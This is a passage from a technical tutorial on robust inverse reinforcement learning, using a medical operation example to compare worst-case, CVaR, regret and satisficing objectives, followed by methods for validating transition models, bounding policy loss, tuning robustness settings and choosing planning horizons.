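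A has known rewards but an uncertain success rate, and C has a certain outcome of unknown value. Caution about the reward therefore favours A, while caution about the transitions, with the rewards held fixed, favours C. A planner who is cautious about both compares 0.526 for A with 0.569λ + 0.3(1 − λ) for C, and chooses C only if λ is above 0.84.

The regret version of the objective gives a third answer. If the policy chooses A with probability x and the expert does so with probability 0.75, their returns differ by

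(x − 0.75)(0.8 − θ).

A policy that chooses A more often than the expert does worse than the expert if θ = 0.9, and one that chooses A less often does worse under the other three values. With λ = 0, the best policy is to choose A 75% of the time, as the expert does, which has a CVaR of exactly zero. Always choosing A has a CVaR of −0.004, a loss so small that the planner switches to that policy once λ exceeds 0.07.

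### A performance target

Robust satisficing asks for the least fragile policy that reaches a target τ under p̂. A policy that chooses A with probability x has a mean return of 0.569 + 0.231x, so it needs

x = (τ − 0.569) / 0.231.

One unit of L1 distance lowers p by up to 0.5, which lowers the policy's value by up to x/2, so its fragility is x/2. If the target τ applies to the CVaR instead of the mean, C counts for only 0.3, and x must be (τ − 0.3) / 0.5 to meet the target.

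| Target τ | x for a target on the mean | Fragility | x for a target on the CVaR | Fragility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 0.80 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |

Fragility here measures the shortfall in return directly, whereas Ruan and colleagues' quantities k_s limit flow violations. The two agree in this example if the program treats C's outcome as certain, because each overcounted visit to the good state adds exactly 1 to the shortfall.

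Choosing A more often than the target requires raises the return under p̂ above the target, but it also raises the fragility. With τ = 0.70 on the mean, a policy that always chooses A exceeds the target by 0.10 under p̂. Its fragility is 0.44, compared with 0.28 for a policy that chooses A only as often as the target requires, because p could be far below 0.8.

A lower target shifts the policy toward C, which makes it less sensitive to errors in p. Moving the target from the mean to the CVaR has the opposite effect. At τ = 0.70, protecting against a low θ raises the share of A from 57% to 80% and the fragility from 0.28 to 0.40.

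These fragilities are also calculated with the reward posterior held fixed. With τ = 0.70 on the mean, the guarantee at p = 0.526 is 0.70 − 0.28 × 0.547 = 0.545, but the policy's mean return is only 0.478 if the analyst infers θ again at that p. Always choosing C has a fragility of zero for any target up to 0.569, yet it is still sensitive to errors in p, as its inferred value falls from 0.569 to 0.415.

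### The choices side by side

| Objective | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mean return under p̂ | A | 0.80 against 0.569 |
| Worst-case p, rewards held fixed | C | 0.526 against 0.569 |
| Worst-case p, rewards inferred again | A | 0.526 against 0.415 |
| Mean over the joint posterior | A | 0.78 against 0.56 |
| CVaR of the return over the worst 20% of rewards | A | 0.80 against 0.30 |
| CVaR of the return relative to the expert | A 75% of the time | Any other share does worse than the expert in the tail |
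| Target of 0.70 on the mean | A 57% of the time | The smallest share of A that reaches the target |
| Target of 0.70 on the CVaR | A 80% of the time | C counts for only 0.30 |

### If the expert misjudged the operation

So far the expert has known p. If the expert was mistaken, the inferred θ depends on the success rate that the expert believed in, while the return from A depends on the true one:

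| Rate the expert believed in | Mean of θ | Better choice if p is really 0.526 | Better choice if p is really 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.526 | 0.415 | A | A |
| 0.7 | 0.507 | A | A |
| 0.8 | 0.569 | C | A |
| 1.0 | 0.684 | C | A |

If the operation works 52.6% of the time but the expert believed it works 80% of the time, the original posterior is correct and C is the better choice. Holding the rewards fixed in the worst-case calculation is correct if the expert believed p̂, whatever the true rate is. It is also correct if the expert was right about one hospital but the policy will be used in another where the operation works less often. Viano and colleagues study this kind of mismatch. With a true rate of 52.6%, C is better whenever the expert believed the rate was above about 73%.

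The expert's four choices are not enough to determine which case applies. A belief of 0.8 with θ = 0.58 predicts the same choices as a belief of 0.526 with θ = 0.31. This is an example of the ambiguity between high rewards and optimistic beliefs that Wei and colleagues describe. In the experiments in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, maximum causal entropy IRL failed to learn the rewards of users with mistaken beliefs when it assumed that those beliefs were correct. It learned accurate rewards once it used beliefs estimated from the users' behaviour.

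*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) notes that tasks with known rewards can supply such an estimate, as well as an estimate of β. Here, the analyst could ask the expert to choose between the operation and an outcome with a known reward of 0.6. An expert who believes the rate is 0.8 would choose the operation 73% of the time, compared with 41% for one who believes it is 0.526. About 25 such choices would usually be enough to tell the two beliefs apart if β is 5.

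That value is also an assumption, and Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, find that IRL is highly sensitive to errors in the model of the expert. The prior limits the effect here because it restricts θ to between 0.3 and 0.9. With p̂ = 0.8, the mean of θ is 0.54 if β = 2 and 0.70 if β = 20, so A remains the nominal choice. The CVaR is more sensitive. At β = 20 it rises from 0.30 to 0.67 for C, and a policy with a CVaR target of 0.70 then needs to choose A only 23% of the time instead of 80%.

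## Checking the policy and choosing the settings

Analysts cannot score a policy learned by IRL against known labels, as they could a classifier, because nobody observes the true reward and the recorded transitions are the only evidence of the true dynamics. They can still test each part of the method separately, starting with the transition model because all the later checks use it.

### Testing the transition model

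The analyst sets aside perhaps a fifth of the records, estimates P̂ from the rest, and compares its predictions with the held-out outcomes. All records from one patient should go on the same side of the split, because successive transitions from the same patient tend to be alike.

An average score mostly reflects the expert's usual actions, so the comparison needs to be made separately for each state and action. In an earlier example, a few lucky records led the analyst to estimate that action 3 reaches the good state with probability 0.95, when the true probability was 0.1. Five held-out uses of action 3 would almost certainly reveal the error, because the chance that at most two of them reach the good state is 99% at the true probability but only 0.1% at the estimated one.

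Held-out records from the same expert have the same gaps and biases as the training records. In the earlier example, testing on them would not reveal the effect of the unrecorded blood pressure, because it distorts both sets in the same way.

The analyst should therefore also compare the learned policy's occupancy measure with the number of records. A state-action pair can distort the predicted return by up to

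γ × u(s, a) × (probability that P̂ may misplace) × (range of the next states' values).

In the three-state example, a policy that always takes the same action in the start state has 5.26 discounted visits there, and the next states' values differ by 1. If the data contain 993 uses of that action, the error in the return is at most about 0.2 under the 95% L1 bound. With 7 uses, the error could be as large as 2.4, while the best possible return is 3.32. The occupancy measure depends on P̂, so the analyst should repeat the comparison under several posterior samples of the transition model.

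### Predicting held-out choices

To test the reward posterior, the analyst holds out some of the demonstrations, infers the posterior from the rest, and averages the Boltzmann probability of each held-out choice over the posterior samples. These probabilities should at least beat a uniform guess. Holding out whole states is best, because copying the expert's action frequencies would also predict well in states that the training data cover.

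Good predictions do not prove that the reward is right. In the operation example, assuming a high success rate and a high value for the drug predicted the same choices as assuming a low success rate and a lower value for the drug. Choices at a second hospital with a different success rate would be a stronger test of the reward.

The analyst can also test the method in a simulation where the true reward is known:

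1. Draw a reward from the prior and a transition model from the Dirichlet posterior.
2. Simulate as many expert choices as the real data contain.
3. Infer the reward using P̂, as in the real analysis.
4. Repeat many times, and count how often the 90% intervals contain the true reward.

A similar test showed that AVRIL's intervals were overconfident, but that test used exact transition probabilities. Drawing a different model in step 1 also shows how much the errors in P̂ matter.

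### Bounding the loss from posterior samples

Even a well-tested posterior leaves open how much the policy could lose. Brown and Niekum's *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* estimates this from the posterior samples. Their loss is the optimal return under a reward minus the policy's return under the same reward. The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw N rewards by MCMC, with the absolute values of the weights summing to 1. Without this limit, rescaling the reward could make the loss any size.
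2. Compute the policy's loss under each reward.
3. Sort the losses from smallest to largest.
4. For a bound on the loss at quantile q with 95% confidence, report the loss at position Nq + 1.645 √(Nq(1 − q)) − 0.5, rounded up.

The grid experiments ran 10,000 MCMC steps, discarded the first 100 and kept every 20th of the rest, which left 495 samples. For q = 0.95, the plain quantile would be the 471st smallest loss, but the bound uses the 478th to allow for the limited number of samples. A bound at q = 0.99 needs at least 299 independent samples, because with fewer there is more than a 5% chance that all of them fall below the true quantile.

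The tests used 200 random grids of 81 squares with γ = 0.9. The table shows how much each bound exceeded the true loss on average. The older bound comes from a general inequality by Syed and Schapire.

| Bound | 1 demonstration | 5 demonstrations | 9 demonstrations | Bound held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior samples, q = 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 98% |
| Posterior samples, q = 0.99 | 1.14 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 100% |
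| Syed and Schapire | 142.59 | 63.77 | 47.53 | 100% |

No loss in these grids can exceed 10, so the older bound gives no information at these sample sizes. The older bound would need 23,146 demonstrations to be as tight as the new bound is with one.

In a driving simulator, Brown and Niekum used the bound to rank three policies from a single demonstration of safe driving. It correctly ranked the safe driver first (0.85), followed by a driver who ignored other cars (1.09) and one who tried to hit them (2.44). A worst-case bound based on feature totals ranked the safe driver last, because that driver preferred the right lane while the demonstration used all the lanes.

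The accuracy of the bound depends on the likelihood used in the inference. When the demonstrator took a random action 20% of the time, values of β above 1 and up to 10 gave accurate bounds. With β = 50, the inference treated the random actions as deliberate, and the bound was often below the true loss.

The grid tests also used the exact transition model. If the analyst uses P̂ for both the posterior and the losses, the bound doesn't account for errors in P̂. A safer version pairs each reward with its own sampled transition model and computes both returns under that model. In the earlier example, the policy that always operates has a loss of 0.10 at q = 0.99 when the success rate is fixed at 0.8, but about 0.18 when the rate varies too.

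### Perturbing the model

A perturbation curve shows how quickly the policy's return falls as the transition model moves away from P̂. The analyst fixes the policy, generates many models at each of several distances from P̂, and plots the median and a low percentile of the return against distance.

In the contamination test for robust satisficing, Ruan and colleagues measured the L1 distance summed over all state-action pairs. With targets of 80% and 85% of the nominal optimum, the policies usually reached their predicted returns even under distant models. Policies from robust MDPs with radii of 0.05 and 0.1 fell short of their predictions in nearly half of cases or more. But a policy can pass this test simply because its prediction was low, as in the river-swim results, so the plot should show the return as well as the shortfall.

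Random perturbations can also make a policy look safer than it is, because many of them barely change the expected value of the next state and some raise it. The analyst should add a worst-case curve, computed with the robust Bellman equation for a fixed policy.

In IRL, each curve needs a second version in which the analyst re-infers the reward under every perturbed model. In the operation example, the curve for the policy that always chooses the drug is flat if the reward stays fixed, but slopes down with the success rate if the analyst re-infers it.

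### Choosing the radius, the CVaR settings or the target

We can't use these checks to choose the settings if we run them on the same P̂ we used for planning. The ordinary plan has the highest return under P̂ by definition, so a comparison under P̂ always favours a radius of zero, or a target equal to the nominal optimum. *Data-Driven Robust Optimization* (2014) warns of a similar bias when a user solves the problem with several uncertainty sets and keeps the one with the best objective value.

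Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, studied how the discount factor used in planning affects the resulting policy. They sampled 1,000 random problems with 10 states and 2 actions, and estimated each transition model from 2 to 20 observations per state-action pair. As the planning discount factor rose towards the true value of 0.99, the policy's performance kept improving under the estimated model, but under the true model it improved at first and then got worse.

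Cross-validation avoids planning and testing on the same data. *Residuals-based distributionally robust optimization with covariate information* (2020) sets out such a procedure for choosing a radius in one-stage decisions. An IRL version could work as follows:

1. Split the trajectories into five groups.
2. Leave out one group. Estimate P̂ and the reward samples from the other four, and compute a policy for each candidate setting.
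3. Estimate a second transition model and a second set of reward samples from the group left out, and score every policy on them.
4. Repeat for each group, choose the setting with the best average score, and plan again with all the data.

A small group will lack records for many state-action pairs. If a policy often visits those pairs, its score mostly reflects the placeholder probabilities, so the analyst should also report how much of the policy's occupancy the held-out data cover.

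Using a single held-out set takes less computation than cross-validation, but *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) notes that cross-validation has better statistical properties. *Data-Driven Robust Optimization* proves that an uncertainty set chosen on held-out data keeps its guarantee, but does not prove this for cross-validation. An analyst who needs a formal guarantee can instead take the radius from a concentration bound, although the result is usually more cautious than necessary. *Data-driven robust Markov decision processes on Borel spaces* (2026) proves that with a suitable radius of this kind, the worst-case value holds from every starting state at once with high probability.

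Cross-validation may also show that the setting hardly matters. Ruan and colleagues searched radii from 0 to 1.8 for the robust MDP in their machine-replacement problem, and the two best were 0.2 and 1.2. When such different radii perform about equally well, the shape of the set may deserve more attention. *Optimizing Norm-Bounded Weighted Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs* (2019) argues that shape often matters more than size, and chooses the weights on the next states to suit the value function.

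The choice of the CVaR level α and the weight λ on the mean depends partly on how much risk the user accepts. Selecting them by average return will tend to favour λ = 1, which ignores risk. To tune BROIL for their comparison with the return-risk model, Ruan and colleagues tried five values of λ with risk levels of 5, 10 and 15%. A user could plot the mean and the CVaR for a similar grid on fresh samples, then choose the trade-off. For a performance target, the candidate values should range from an acceptable minimum to the nominal optimum.

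### Planning over a shorter horizon

The results of Jiang and colleagues suggest another way to limit the damage from a poor model, which is to plan with a lower discount factor than the true one. Write H = 1/(1 − γ) for the planning horizon and H₀ for the true horizon. With rewards between 0 and 1 and n observations per state-action pair, they prove that the loss is at most

H₀ − H + 2H² √( log(2|S||A||Π| / δ) / (2n) )

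with probability 1 − δ. Here |Π| is the number of policies that could be optimal at horizon H under some transition model. The difference H₀ − H is the cost of ignoring the distant future. The last term is the cost of errors in P̂, which shrinks with more data and grows quickly with H, partly because a longer horizon gives the planner more policies to overfit with.

The bound explains the direction of the effect but not its size. For the random problems above with 20 observations per pair, the bound is lowest at γ = 0, where it guarantees only that the loss is below 99.8, and no loss can exceed 100 anyway. In the experiments, the best discount factor was well above zero and rose with the amount of data.

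*On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu, 2025) found a similar effect when the transition model is known but demonstrations are scarce. The experiments used four kinds of grid with 100 or 225 states, 9 actions and a true discount factor of 0.99. For each of 10 environments per task, Xu and colleagues split the demonstrations 80/20 into training and validation sets and tried 20 discount factors. They kept the one whose policy disagreed with the expert in the fewest validation states.

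The best discount factor was below 0.99 in all four tasks at every amount of data. With cross-validation, the policy made almost as few errors as one from an oracle that trained on all the demonstrations and checked every state. Maximum entropy IRL gave similar results with a true horizon of 20 steps. That test generated new demonstrations for each horizon but kept the total number of steps fixed, so shorter horizons had more starting points, which may have helped them.

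The theorem in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* is weaker evidence than the paper's experiments. It has the same form as the bound above, with the number of demonstrated choices in place of n, but the derivation in the appendix gives an error term that grows with that number instead of shrinking. Under the stated bound, the best horizon would also lengthen steadily as data accumulate, but in the experiments the best discount factor started high, fell sharply and then gradually rose. Xu and colleagues suggest that when there are very few demonstrations, a long horizon helps to extend them to nearby states.

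Their score measures agreement with the expert rather than return, and neither study combines a reward inferred from demonstrations with an estimated transition model. An analyst can still add the discount factor to the cross-validation grid, as long as each reward is later used with the discount factor used to infer it. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) chooses a separate horizon for each state, based on the model error accumulated around it.

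### Symptoms, causes and remedies

| Symptom | Likely causes | Remedies |
|---|---|---|
| High predicted return in states the data never visit | The policy exploits errors in P̂ | Compare occupancy with counts; penalize or widen the set for rarely observed pairs; collect data on them |
| The policy refuses all risk | The ambiguity set is too large or badly shaped; a few implausible rewards dominate the CVaR | Tune the radius on held-out data; weight the set; raise λ; measure regret against the expert |
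| No policy meets the target | τ is above the nominal optimum, or above the best CVaR if the target applies to the CVaR | Compute that maximum first and set τ below it; check whether someone rescaled or shifted the rewards |
| The posterior collapses on one reward | β is too high; the prior is too narrow; the chain is stuck; the method treats P̂ as exact | Restart the chain from several points; try lower values of β and a wider prior; sample the transition model too |
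| Results flip when the analyst re-estimates P̂ | Two actions are nearly tied; the data on one of them are thin; the reward depends only on the state | Repeat the analysis over posterior samples; collect data on the thin action; allow rewards on actions |

The likelihood can also be sensitive to imbalanced demonstrations, in which some state-action pairs appear much more often than others. Brown and Niekum removed duplicate pairs for this reason, but this discards useful information when the expert is noisy. An expert who chose action 1 in 73 of 100 decisions would appear to have chosen each action once, as if indifferent between them.

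### When to collect more data

Collecting more transition data is the better remedy when the preferred action depends on which transition model in the ambiguity set is used and the analyst can safely observe the uncertain action. In the operation example, 10 more operations with the same success rate would be enough for the worst-case planner to choose the operation. An action with only 7 records needs about 180 more to narrow the 95% bound on its success rate from 51 percentage points to 10.

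*Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) compares two remedies, more training data and a larger radius, in simulations with known costs. At most radii, more data slightly lowered the average cost and greatly reduced its variation. A larger radius raised the average cost without consistently reducing the variation.

If the loss stays high even with the transition model fixed, the analyst needs more demonstrations instead. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2019) describes a method that asks the expert what to do in the state with the highest loss bound, and stops when every state's bound is below a threshold. In one test on a grid with barriers, choosing states at random took 3.45 times as many demonstrations as this method did to bring the worst loss below 0.01.

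They suggest expressing the threshold as a share of the optimal return, such as 5%. As with performance targets, that share changes if the analyst adds a constant to every reward.

More records from the same source cannot correct for an unrecorded variable, an expert's mistaken beliefs or a move to a hospital with different patients. Better measurement or a randomized trial can address an unrecorded variable, and tasks with known rewards can help identify mistaken beliefs. Robustness is most useful when the analyst cannot observe a change of environment in advance, or when trying the uncertain action would put patients at risk.
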